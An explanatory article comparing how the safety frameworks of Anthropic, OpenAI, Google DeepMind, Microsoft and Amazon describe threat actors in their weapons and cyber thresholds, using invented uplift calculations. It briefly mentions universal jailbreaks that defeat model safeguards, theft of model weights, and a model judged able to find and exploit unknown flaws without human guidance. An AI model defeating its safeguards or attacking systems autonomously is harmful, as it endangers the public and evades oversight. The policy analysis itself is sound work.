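# How Meta, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and other AI developers describe threat actors in their safety frameworks

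## What a threat actor description does in a safety framework

A safety framework is an AI developer's plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Developers publish these plans under different names, such as Responsible Scaling Policy or Preparedness Framework. Most cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and large cyberattacks, and many also cover AI systems that automate AI research or escape human control. Usually, if a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back.

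A model that can explain how to make a weapon causes harm only if someone uses the explanation. Developers therefore tend to describe a threat actor in their thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks. A threat actor is the person, group or state that the developer imagines misusing the model. The description is often only a few words long ("a low-skilled actor", "an expert"), but it helps determine how capable a model must become before the developer has to act.

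### The Seoul commitments and the frameworks that followed

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea of a safety framework to 2023, when METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed it and Anthropic published the first example. On May 21, 2024, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The sixteen initial signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu AI from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

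Signatories to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. They agreed to explain how they chose the thresholds, give specific examples of situations that would cross them, and monitor how close a model comes to them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risk below the thresholds.

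The commitments were voluntary. A company could define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, and it did not have to describe a threat actor. Under the commitments, however, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. That assessment is partly guesswork if the threshold refers to a "low-skilled actor" and nobody can tell who counts as one.

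By December 2025, METR counted twelve developers with published frameworks. Ten are among the original sixteen signatories, and the other two are Magic, a coding-model start-up, and the chipmaker NVIDIA. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI.

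| Developer | Safety framework | Version or date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, July 8, 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Version 2, April 15, 2025 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | May 28, 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.0, 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Published by February 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Published by February 2025 |
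| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Published by February 2025 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Published by February 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Published by February 2025, revised later |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | 2024 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Published by December 2025 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Published by December 2025 |
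| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Published by December 2025 |

The Anthropic and OpenAI rows show the newest versions known in the second half of 2026. The other rows are based on METR's December 2025 list, an earlier METR list dated February 8, 2025, and the references in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Some of those developers may have revised their texts since. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its older document, the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still judged a new model by the existing thresholds.

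Law has prompted some of these revisions. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026 (*OmniCompliance-100K*, 2026). It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework and to describe the thresholds they use for catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties on large developers.

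Anthropic published a separate compliance plan for the Californian law in December 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, whose introduction gives the Californian and European rules as the reasons for the document. It does not mention New York's RAISE Act, so the evidence that this law caused any rewrite is weaker. Other revisions had other causes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes its new structure to a collective action problem, in which a developer that pauses alone may leave the least careful developers to set the pace.

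### The parts of a threshold sentence

Here is an invented threshold, simpler than most real ones:

*The model makes it substantially more likely that a person with a bachelor's degree in chemistry could produce a known nerve agent, compared with the same person using textbooks and a search engine.*

It has four parts:

- who acts: a person with a bachelor's degree in chemistry
- how much the model helps: enough to make success "substantially more likely"
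- what the actor achieves: the production of a known nerve agent
- compared with which other tools: textbooks and a search engine

The amount of help and the comparison tools together make up uplift, which is how much better an actor does with the model than with other available tools. One way to write it is as a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(success | actor, model) − P(success | actor, other tools)

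A threat actor description determines both what the actor can do with the model's help and what they could have done without it, and the difference between the two is what the model adds.

The outcome matters because a known threat copies an existing weapon or agent, while a novel one has properties that no existing weapon or agent has. Developers often associate the two with different kinds of actors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives example threat scenarios that pair known chemical weapons with low- and moderate-skilled actors, and novel biological weapons with high-skilled ones.

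Developers disagree most openly about the comparison tools. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools of 2021, and Anthropic has used 2023 as its baseline. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon compare a new model with whatever is available at the time, as the Frontier Model Forum describes. If a company releases a model no better than a rival's that anyone can download, the chemistry graduate may gain a great deal compared with the tools of 2021 but nothing compared with current tools, so the model doesn't cross the threshold under a moving baseline. The Forum warns that a moving baseline allows "risk creep", in which many models each add a little risk and the total grows large. However, a developer that keeps a fixed baseline could fall behind competitors with looser safeguards.

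An actor's abilities also depend on the baseline, the tools the actor is assumed to have without the new model. The same description can fit a graduate with textbooks and a graduate with last year's best chatbot, but the second can do more even before using the new model.

### Changing only the actor

Suppose, with invented numbers, that making the nerve agent takes five steps and that failure at any step ruins the attempt. An experienced synthetic chemist without the model succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, the chemist finishes 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, of the time. The chemistry graduate succeeds at each step 30 percent of the time and finishes about 0.24 percent of the time.

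If the model prevents half of each person's failures, the chemist's success rate rises to 95 percent per step and 77 percent overall. The graduate's rises to 65 percent per step but only about 12 percent overall. Whether a model meets a threshold can therefore depend on which actor the threshold specifies, even if the rest of the wording is the same. If the threshold requires the graduate to succeed more often than not, this model falls far short, and only a much better one that raised the graduate's success rate to about 87 percent per step would meet it.

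A less skilled person needs help with more of the work, and a different kind of help. An expert can find and fix the errors in a rough answer, but a novice may not know which question to ask or recognize that an experiment has failed. The examples in OpenAI's CBRN tiers follow this pattern. Those for the lowest tier include general information that an expert must interpret before anyone can act on it. The next tier concerns novices, and the model's help resembles direct contact with a specialist and enables the user to troubleshoot successfully.

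With the other parts of a threshold held constant, describing a lower-skilled actor usually makes the threshold more permissive. If a developer replaces "a chemistry graduate" with "a person with no training", a model has to be more capable to meet the threshold, so the safeguards start later. The change may seem more cautious because the new wording describes a more alarming situation, since far more people have no training than have a chemistry degree.

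The word "usually" is needed for two reasons. First, the order depends on how a developer measures help. In the example, the chemist gains 18 percentage points and the graduate 11, but the graduate's chance of success grows about 48 times while the chemist's grows by less than a third. If "substantially more likely" means a large multiple, the graduate crosses the threshold first. A model can add little for an expert who could almost certainly make the known weapon unaided, so a threshold about helping that expert might never be crossed.

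Safety frameworks seldom change only the threat actor from one tier to the next. OpenAI's three CBRN tiers run from giving experts minor help, to helping novices create known threats, to helping experts develop highly dangerous novel ones. The required capability rises with each tier, even though the actor goes from expert to novice and back to expert. The third tier is harder to reach than the second because it involves novel threats, so a reader who looked only at the actor would rank the tiers wrongly.

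### Misuse and theft

Frameworks also describe people who try to steal a model. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. METR found that eleven of the twelve frameworks include measures to protect weights and nine include capability thresholds. Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's frameworks lack thresholds.

The thief's relevant skill is breaking into computer networks or abusing a position inside the company. In a security passage, a phrase such as "well-resourced" describes how much an attacker can spend on the theft, which indicates how strong the developer's defences must be. In a capability threshold, the same phrase describes how much a group can spend on building a weapon, which affects how capable the model must be before the rule applies.

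The two descriptions can appear close together. In Anthropic's current policy, the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons concerns people with basic technical training. The recommended safeguards cover both misuse through the company's products and "opportunistic theft of model weights". For novel weapons, the policy suggests security at roughly level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which grades defences by the strength of the attackers they can stop. That grade does not describe the weapon-maker in the threshold. One group could steal a model and then use it to build a weapon, but its skill at theft is a poor guide to how much help it would need in the laboratory.

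### Three tests of precision

An actor description is precise enough to apply if it gives good answers to these questions:

1. Does the text bound the actor's skill from below and above?
2. Does it state the actor's field, group size and resources?
3. Would two assessors put the same person in the same class?

A threat actor description that sets only a minimum or only a maximum level of expertise can produce a reassuring result about the same model. "A person with a bachelor's degree in chemistry" sets only a minimum, so it includes chemistry professors. An assessor who recruited professors for a trial might find that they did well without the model, and so record little uplift. "A person without a doctorate" sets only a maximum, so an assessor could recruit people who had never entered a laboratory, watch them fail even with the model's help, and conclude that the model was below the threshold.

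Field, group size and resources matter because an attempt takes more than skill. The invented threshold specifies a field and a single person but leaves out money and equipment. A graduate working in a garage and a graduate with evening access to a university laboratory both fit it, but they would need different amounts of help. Writers sometimes treat skill and resources as interchangeable, although a skilled person may have no laboratory and a rich group can hire experts. The Frontier Model Forum's description of heightened risk, for example, includes a model that lets "low-skilled actors" build chemical weapons once restricted to "well-resourced states".

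Agreement between assessors is the hardest of the three to secure, and it matters most where a framework sorts people into skill tiers, ranked classes such as low, medium and high. Two assessors assigning tiers from the same short biographies might disagree somewhat about a third-year chemistry student and a physicist who writes software. They would disagree more about a laboratory technician with no degree and twenty years at the bench, since someone who went by education would rank the technician low and someone who went by practical experience would rank the technician high. An anchor, a concrete example that clarifies a vague word, settles such cases only if it specifies which quality determines the tier. The Seoul signatories' standard, that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, comes close to requiring such agreement.

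A description can do well on all three counts and still describe someone who would not be involved in any plausible attack. It also can't make up for vague wording elsewhere in the sentence. Two assessors who agree exactly on who the chemistry graduate is may still disagree about whether a rise from 0.24 to 12 percent is "substantial".

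## How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe the actor

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each describe whom a model would have to help before it crosses a threshold for chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic describes the actor by education for existing kinds of weapon, and by money and staff for new ones. OpenAI refers to a "novice" and an "expert". Google, which owns Google DeepMind and publishes its framework, describes the actor by resources. None of the three companies says in its main framework who would carry out a cyberattack.

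### The versions in force

Anthropic's current wording is in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is currently at version 3.1, which replaced the 2025 text on April 17, 2026.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds at two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* has three numbered tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation.

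When OpenAI (2026) announced the Frontier Governance Framework, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer framework applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the Frontier Governance Framework includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI still describes the weapon-makers in almost identical words in both, because the newer framework's Tier 2 and Tier 3 for CBRN repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds.

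OpenAI plans to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, which may change this wording. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI decided to do this after signs that a new model, Astra, was close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

### Known weapons

Anthropic's threshold for existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons applies to models that could significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)". STEM covers science, technology, engineering and mathematics, so the example gives a rough level of education but no field. A microbiology graduate and a software engineering graduate both fit, though the first would need far less help to grow a pathogen. Because the degree is only an example, people who learned on the job could fit too. Anthropic doesn't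 mention money or equipment.

To meet the threshold, the model must help these people enough that they can make or obtain a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage and deploy it. It does not limit the size of a group, but Anthropic refers to "individual users and relatively small teams" in the safeguards recommended for this threshold.

In a note on a May 2025 revision, Anthropic described the danger as "large numbers of users" with access to an unguarded model. It thought they would more likely get that access through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests, than by stealing the model. This focus on numbers helps explain the interest in people with ordinary training, since very few science graduates want to build a weapon but there are millions of them.

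OpenAI's High threshold concerns help to "novice" actors, which it defines as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". This novice has some training, whereas a novice in the everyday sense might have none. The background must be relevant to the task, while Anthropic's STEM degree need not be. OpenAI gives no example of how much training counts as basic, so a second-year biology student, a hospital laboratory technician and a retired pharmacist might all qualify. A professor of virology might also qualify because the definition sets no maximum, although OpenAI presumably has less skilled people in mind.

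OpenAI's threshold requires the novice to create a known threat but does not mention deploying it. On a literal reading, someone who made a toxin but had no means of spreading it could count towards OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. However, OpenAI links the threshold to the broader risk of more frequent chemical or biological terrorism by non-state actors.

OpenAI also considers the actor when it decides which dangers to track. One of its five criteria is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that existing tools, such as those of 2021, could not produce it at that scale, at that cost or "by that threat actor". A novice making a nerve agent with a model's help would therefore be net new, even though government laboratories made nerve agents long before 2021.

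Google's critical capability level for CBRN weapons describes the actor by resources, not education. It covers models that give "low to medium resourced actors" uplift in reference scenarios, "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". This description fits both an experienced biochemist working alone in a rented garage and a small group with some savings and no scientists, though they would need very different kinds of help. The reference scenarios presumably specify which of them an assessor should consider, but Google does not describe the scenarios alongside the threshold or say there how much money counts as "low" or "medium".

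Because Google measures expected harm, the number of people who might try also matters. Google gives no formula, but a natural reading for any one kind of actor is:

added expected harm = attempts × rise in the chance of success × harm per success

In the invented nerve agent example, the model raised the chemistry graduate's chance of success by about 11 percentage points and the experienced chemist's by about 18. If ten graduates and two chemists tried, the model would add about 1.1 successes among the graduates and 0.4 among the chemists. The weaker actors would account for most of the added harm even though each gained less. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, so models already on the market don't reduce it. They can still affect whether Google releases a model, because Google considers what other public models offer when it judges whether the remaining risk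 is acceptable.

Version 3.1 also introduced a lower CBRN level, which Google calls a tracked capability level. It covers the same low- to medium-resourced actors as the higher level, but their attacks would cause "significant but not severe harm". Anthropic and OpenAI change both the weapon and the actor between their levels.

Google also bases its security recommendation for the model on who it expects to use the model to build a weapon. It expects actors with low to medium resources to gain the most from a model's help with CBRN weapons, and it thinks they are probably less able to steal the model than OC3 groups, the third of five classes of attacker in a scheme by RAND. It therefore recommends security somewhat above RAND's level 2, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. This reasoning is weaker if one group steals the weights and another uses them.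 Google acknowledges that a leak of the weights could be highly damaging.

### Novel weapons

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a model that could replace scarce human expertise, allowing a "well-resourced team" to design and deploy a new agent from start to finish. Without the model, the team would have to recruit "one of a small number of world-leading specialists". The threshold covers weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

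Footnotes clarify most of the vague terms. A well-resourced team is, for example, a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading international universities. The "small number" of specialists might be in the hundreds. "Without the model" means, for example, with only the best AI models of 2023. An assessor therefore has a fairly concrete question to test, which is whether a funded team with support from recent PhDs could use the new model to do what would otherwise take one of a few hundred specialists.

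Anthropic does not say how many people are in the team or what subjects their doctorates are in, and "millions of dollars" could mean two million or several hundred million. Anthropic also says it is focusing on teams that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors". An assessor could use that sentence to exclude a team that meets the description but resembles no known group.

Anthropic adopted the current wording of the threshold on May 26, 2026, in version 3.3 of the policy, "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the new threshold among the changes since the company's previous report.

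OpenAI's Critical threshold is met if the model can enable "an expert" to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, but it doesn't specify the expert's field, degree or amount of experience. Both the recent PhDs in Anthropic's team and the specialist they lack could be experts under this wording, although Anthropic's threshold depends on the difference between them. If an assessor pictures a recent PhD, the model has to supply a great deal of specialist judgement. It may have much less to add for one of the few hundred leading specialists, and it may be hard to show that the specialist could not have managed alone.

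OpenAI is more specific about the weapon. Its example is a new agent comparable to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's Class A agents, which OpenAI describes as having high mortality and spreading easily. A model also reaches the Critical threshold if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat "without human intervention". In that case, the agent can be a known one if it is regulated.

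In 2026, OpenAI carried both routes over into Tier 3 of the Frontier Governance Framework, again without defining "expert" there, and kept the definition of "novice" in Tier 2. The descriptions of the actor in OpenAI's weapons thresholds have therefore hardly changed since April 2025. The main addition is Tier 1, which includes minor help to experts.

OpenAI has treated a model as having crossed a new threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. This practice may limit the effect of vague wording, because a dispute about who counts as a novice would matter less if OpenAI acknowledged the uncertainty.

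### States and nuclear weapons

In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially improve the ability of "moderately resourced state programs" to develop CBRN weapons. The company rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and neither weapons threshold in version 3.4 mentions states.

The current description still covers a government programme with millions of dollars and a staff of recent PhDs. It also covers a private group with the same means, which the 2025 wording left out. It is less clear whether the description covers a state that already employs leading specialists. A model might speed up that state's work considerably, but the current threshold concerns replacing expertise that a team lacks.

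States do appear in Anthropic's recommended safeguards. Earlier versions of the policy listed the controls required at each safety level. For future models, Anthropic prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue and which actors the argument should cover. The actors become stronger as the models do:

- For known weapons, the argument covers individual users and relatively small teams.
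- For novel weapons, it extends to "well-resourced and -staffed threat actors".
- For models that can automate AI research, it covers users backed by "top-tier states" and malicious insiders, up to and including the company's own chief executive.

These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to meeting them alone.

OpenAI and Google mention states less. OpenAI refers to non-state actors when describing the risk at its High threshold for weapons, and its Critical threshold would cover an expert working for a government as well as one working alone. Google mentions "well-resourced state actors" in a cyber passage, as actors who might steal a model.

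None of the three says much about who might use nuclear or radiological weapons, though a state might seem the obvious actor. Anthropic's current weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. Google includes nuclear and radiological weapons under the same phrase about low to medium resourced actors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists them as a subject for further research and names no actor. Its Frontier Governance Framework says that much of the necessary information is classified and that a bomb-maker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. It concludes that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting.

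### Cyberattacks

The four thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concern known weapons, novel weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, and none covers cyberattacks. Anthropic deals with cyber offence in its Frontier Compliance Framework, the company's compliance plan for the Californian law, which it says has a tiered system for evaluating models. It still treats the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary statement of best practice.

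OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets cyber thresholds, but it describes the targets and the model's independence rather than the attacker. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only "a high level desired goal".

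OpenAI has already applied the Critical threshold to Astra. In August 2026, preliminary evidence in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) suggested that Astra might meet the threshold, and on September 1 OpenAI concluded that it did. OpenAI says that Astra, given suitable tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in a wide range of strongly defended systems without "a person guiding each step", so the company did not have to decide how skilled the user would be.

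Leaving out the actor makes some sense at this level. If a model can run an attack from a single instruction, the skill of the person giving it matters little. The omission makes less sense for High, because a model might automate the discovery of vulnerabilities and still need an experienced operator to choose a target, break in and avoid detection. Such a model would help a professional criminal group far more than a teenager, but it could meet the threshold regardless of whom it helps.

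OpenAI partly filled this gap in the Frontier Governance Framework. Tier 2 for cyber offence reuses the High wording but refers to "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". The phrase limits the attacker's size but not its skill or budget. A ransomware gang of eight experienced programmers is a small organisation, and so is a political group whose members have never written code. Read literally, the phrase excludes a lone hacker, although OpenAI probably did not intend that. Tiers 1 and 3 do not describe an attacker.

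Google's cyber threshold covers models that provide "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm at severe scale, but Google does not specify who receives the uplift. An assessor could get different results for an amateur, a criminal gang and an intelligence agency. The reference to expected harm suggests adding up the effect across all types of attacker, which would require estimates of how many there are of each type and how often they attack.

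### People as a standard of comparison

The remaining thresholds have no threat actor either, though several mention people. Anthropic would consider its automated research threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement compares the model's effect to that of giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google refers to the work of any of its own teams that improve AI capabilities. OpenAI also compares the model with "expert" humans in the loss of control tiers of the Frontier Governance Framework. These experts are a benchmark for the model's capabilities and not users of the model, so the comparison doesn't clarify who counts as an expert in the weapons threshold.

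Google has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google does not describe who would direct the manipulation. OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation because it thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

| Threshold | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
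| Known chemical and biological weapons | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | "novice" actors: "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | "low to medium resourced actors" |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | "well-resourced team", such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | "an expert", or no human actor | Same phrase; no separate threshold |
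| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | No actor named | Same phrase |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy | No actor in the Preparedness Framework; "small organizations" in Tier 2 of the Frontier Governance Framework | No actor named |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy | No tiers | No actor named |
| AI research and loss of control | No threat actor | No threat actor | No threat actor |

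## Microsoft and Amazon: skill levels tied to education

Microsoft and Amazon tie some of their skill levels to education. Microsoft's "expert" has doctoral-level training in a related field, and Amazon's "moderately skilled actor" might understand hacking about as well as an undergraduate who has studied it. These reference points help assessors agree, because it is much easier to check whether someone has a doctorate than whether they are "skilled". But both companies give no such reference point for other actors, including the least skilled person in Microsoft's weapons thresholds and the only person in Amazon's.

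### Microsoft's four risk levels

Microsoft published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2025, fifteen months before OpenAI published a document of the same name. Microsoft first screens its most advanced models with general benchmarks, such as tests of scientific reasoning and software engineering. It then assesses models with frontier capabilities in more depth, rating each one low, medium, high or critical for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy (completing expert-level tasks unaided).

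Microsoft can release a model rated low or medium risk by following its ordinary rules for responsible AI. A model rated high or critical needs further review and more safeguards, and Microsoft releases it only if these lower the rating to medium or low. Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce the risk enough.

A model therefore needs extra safeguards only if it is rated high or critical, and the difference between those two ratings mainly affects security. For a high-risk model, Microsoft plans to defend the weights against most cybercrime groups and against insiders. A critical-risk model needs the company's strongest security, which will probably include tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network that holds the weights. Microsoft acknowledges that these defences need more work.

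### The weapons thresholds as a grid

Microsoft lists its CBRN thresholds by risk level. Rearranging them by actor and threat makes it easier to see which combinations it covers:

| Actor | Known threat | Novel threat | Highly dangerous novel threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert ("PhD level education in related fields") | Medium: "some assistance" to develop it | High: "meaningful uplift" to develop and deliver it | Critical: "meaningful uplift" to develop it |
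| Medium-skilled actor ("e.g., STEM education") | High: "meaningful uplift" to develop and deliver it | No level | No level |
| Low-skilled actor (no example) | Critical: significantly lower barriers to developing and delivering it | No level | No level |

The low level is missing from the grid because it involves no particular actor. It covers models that do not answer questions about CBRN attacks or that give only public information.

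For known threats, the risk level rises as the actor's skill falls. For experts, it rises with the novelty and danger of the weapon.

Under Microsoft's framework, classifying people as experts rather than medium-skilled actors can lower a model's rating. Suppose a model greatly helps people with doctorates in materials science to make and deliver a known chemical weapon. If materials science is a "related field", these people are experts, and the only level that covers experts and known threats is medium, so Microsoft could release the model without extra safeguards. If materials science is not a related field, they are medium-skilled actors with a STEM education, and the model's rating is high.

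Microsoft does not say what the fields must be related to. It most likely means the weapon, but it uses the same phrase for four kinds of weapon. A virologist would be an expert on biological weapons and presumably not on nuclear ones. "PhD level education" is also slightly looser than a PhD, and might include someone who left a doctoral programme shortly before finishing.

"STEM education" refers to a broad group of fields but doesn't specify a level of study. It could mean a university degree, as in Anthropic's "undergraduate STEM degrees", or school chemistry. It could also mean a doctorate in virology, so the phrase would cover virologists if experts were not described separately.

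Microsoft gives no example of a low-skilled actor. By elimination, the term might cover someone without any STEM education, such as a lawyer or a cook. A veteran laboratory technician without a degree is harder to place, since an assessor could judge them by education or by practical experience.

If a model helps the technician enough, its rating is critical if the technician counts as low-skilled and high otherwise. Both ratings require review and safeguards, so misclassifying the technician would be less serious than confusing an expert with a medium-skilled actor. It could still leave the weights with weaker protection than Microsoft intended. It could also make a rating too high. If testers recruited experienced technicians as their "low-skilled" group, they might conclude that a model had reached the critical level when it could do little for a cook.

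### Gaps in the weapons thresholds

Microsoft does not clearly assign a level to a model that gives an expert meaningful uplift with a known threat. Its medium level refers only to "some assistance". Its high level refers to meaningful uplift, but only for an expert with a novel threat or a medium-skilled actor with a known one.

In the hypothetical nerve agent example, a model's help raised the experienced chemist's chance of success from 59 to 77 percent. An assessor could treat "some assistance" as a minimum, so that any larger amount of help to this chemist is still medium. Another could read it as minor help and conclude that a rise of 18 percentage points goes beyond medium without matching anything at high. Both readings are reasonable because Microsoft doesn't define "some" or "meaningful".

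Leaving this combination at medium could be justified for someone who can already make a known weapon, because a model's help may not make them much more dangerous. But Microsoft defines an expert by education. Most people with a doctorate in chemistry have never tried to make a nerve agent, and some of them might fail without help.

In many cases the gap would not affect the rating, because a model that gives a chemist meaningful uplift may also help a chemistry graduate and would then be rated high on that basis. The gap matters more for a model whose advice is valuable but full of errors that only an expert would catch. Such a model could help experts considerably without giving medium-skilled people meaningful uplift, and Microsoft's table does not make clear whether it needs extra safeguards.

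Microsoft also assigns no level to the four combinations of a less skilled actor with a novel threat, but this is probably less important. If a model could guide a cook or an engineering graduate through creating a new biological weapon, it would almost certainly help a virologist do the same, and Microsoft rates that high or critical.

A less obvious problem is that Microsoft's high and critical levels treat delivery, meaning the use or spread of a finished weapon, differently. For experts working on novel threats, the high level requires help to "develop and deliver" the threat, while the critical level requires only help to develop one that is "highly dangerous". Microsoft does not explain the difference, but one possible reason is that a very contagious agent needs little delivery.

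Microsoft does not define "highly dangerous", yet a model's rating could depend entirely on those words. Suppose a model helps a virologist create a new agent but not spread it. If the agent is highly dangerous, the model is rated critical. If the agent is only dangerous, the model fits neither high nor medium, because the high rating requires help with delivery and the medium rating concerns known threats.

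### Microsoft's cyber thresholds

Microsoft ranks cyberattackers by skill too, but does not use education to explain the ranks or give any other examples. Here is the same kind of grid for its cyber thresholds:

| Actor | Low-level phishing, spoofing or social engineering | Finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Novel strategies against hardened targets |
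|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled | Medium | Critical | High | No level |
| Medium-skilled | No level | No level | High | No level |
| Well-resourced and expert | No level | No level | No level | Critical |

At the high level, Microsoft refers to a "low-to-medium skilled actor", which covers two rows of the grid. A low-skilled actor therefore appears at the medium, high and critical levels, depending on the kind of attack. The medium level covers models that partly automate tasks such as choosing and planning a phishing attack but do not carry out the attack. As with weapons, the low level has no actor and involves only public information.

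Some attacks fit two levels. For example, a person with no security training might use a model to find an unknown flaw in the software that controls a city's water pumps, and then to help write an attack that shuts the pumps down. This would match the high level because a low-skilled actor would have carried out a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. Microsoft gives the discovery of "novel zero-day exploit chains" as an example of how a model might help at that level. The attack would also match the critical level because the person would have identified and exploited a major vulnerability.

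Microsoft gives no rule for choosing between the two ratings. A cautious assessor would take the higher one. An assessor who looked for the closest wording might choose the lower one, "high", because that threshold mentions both critical infrastructure and unknown flaws. Choosing "high" would mean requiring weaker security for a model with the same abilities.

The critical threshold could even be easier to reach than the high one. A "major" vulnerability does not have to be new, and attackers often break into systems whose owners have not patched a published flaw. If a model helped an untrained person do this to a small company's server, the model would be critical under the literal wording, while the high level requires much more damage. Microsoft presumably means something more serious, and could make this clear by defining "major".

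At the other end of the scale, Microsoft describes an actor who is both "well-resourced and expert". An experienced hacker working alone or a small criminal gang might be expert without being well resourced. Such people are too skilled for the "low-to-medium" description at the high level, so a model that helped only them to carry out destructive attacks would not clearly fit any level. The weapons thresholds do not have this problem, since Microsoft describes experts there without mentioning money.

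Microsoft's critical threshold is met if the model "enables" the well-resourced expert to develop and execute new strategies. An intelligence agency can already do that, so a strict reader could say that a model only makes the agency faster and doesn't meet the threshold. Microsoft uses "meaningful uplift" for the other attackers at the high and critical levels, and that phrase would be easier to apply to an agency that is already capable.

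There may be good reasons for not using degrees in this table. People can learn to hack at home with a computer and practice targets, so formal education is probably a poorer guide to skill in hacking than in laboratory work. But Microsoft could have tied its levels to practical ability instead. For example, a low-skilled actor could be someone who can run published attack tools but cannot modify them, and a medium-skilled actor someone who can modify them but rarely finds new flaws. Two assessors would still disagree sometimes, but they would be using the same criteria.

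### The February 2026 revision

Microsoft revised its framework in February 2026 and kept the wording of both tables. It describes the revision as a yearly update following the European Code of Practice, California's transparency law and New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI does not mention the New York law. Microsoft also added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the capabilities it tracks, but it is still working on how to test for them and has not set thresholds for either.

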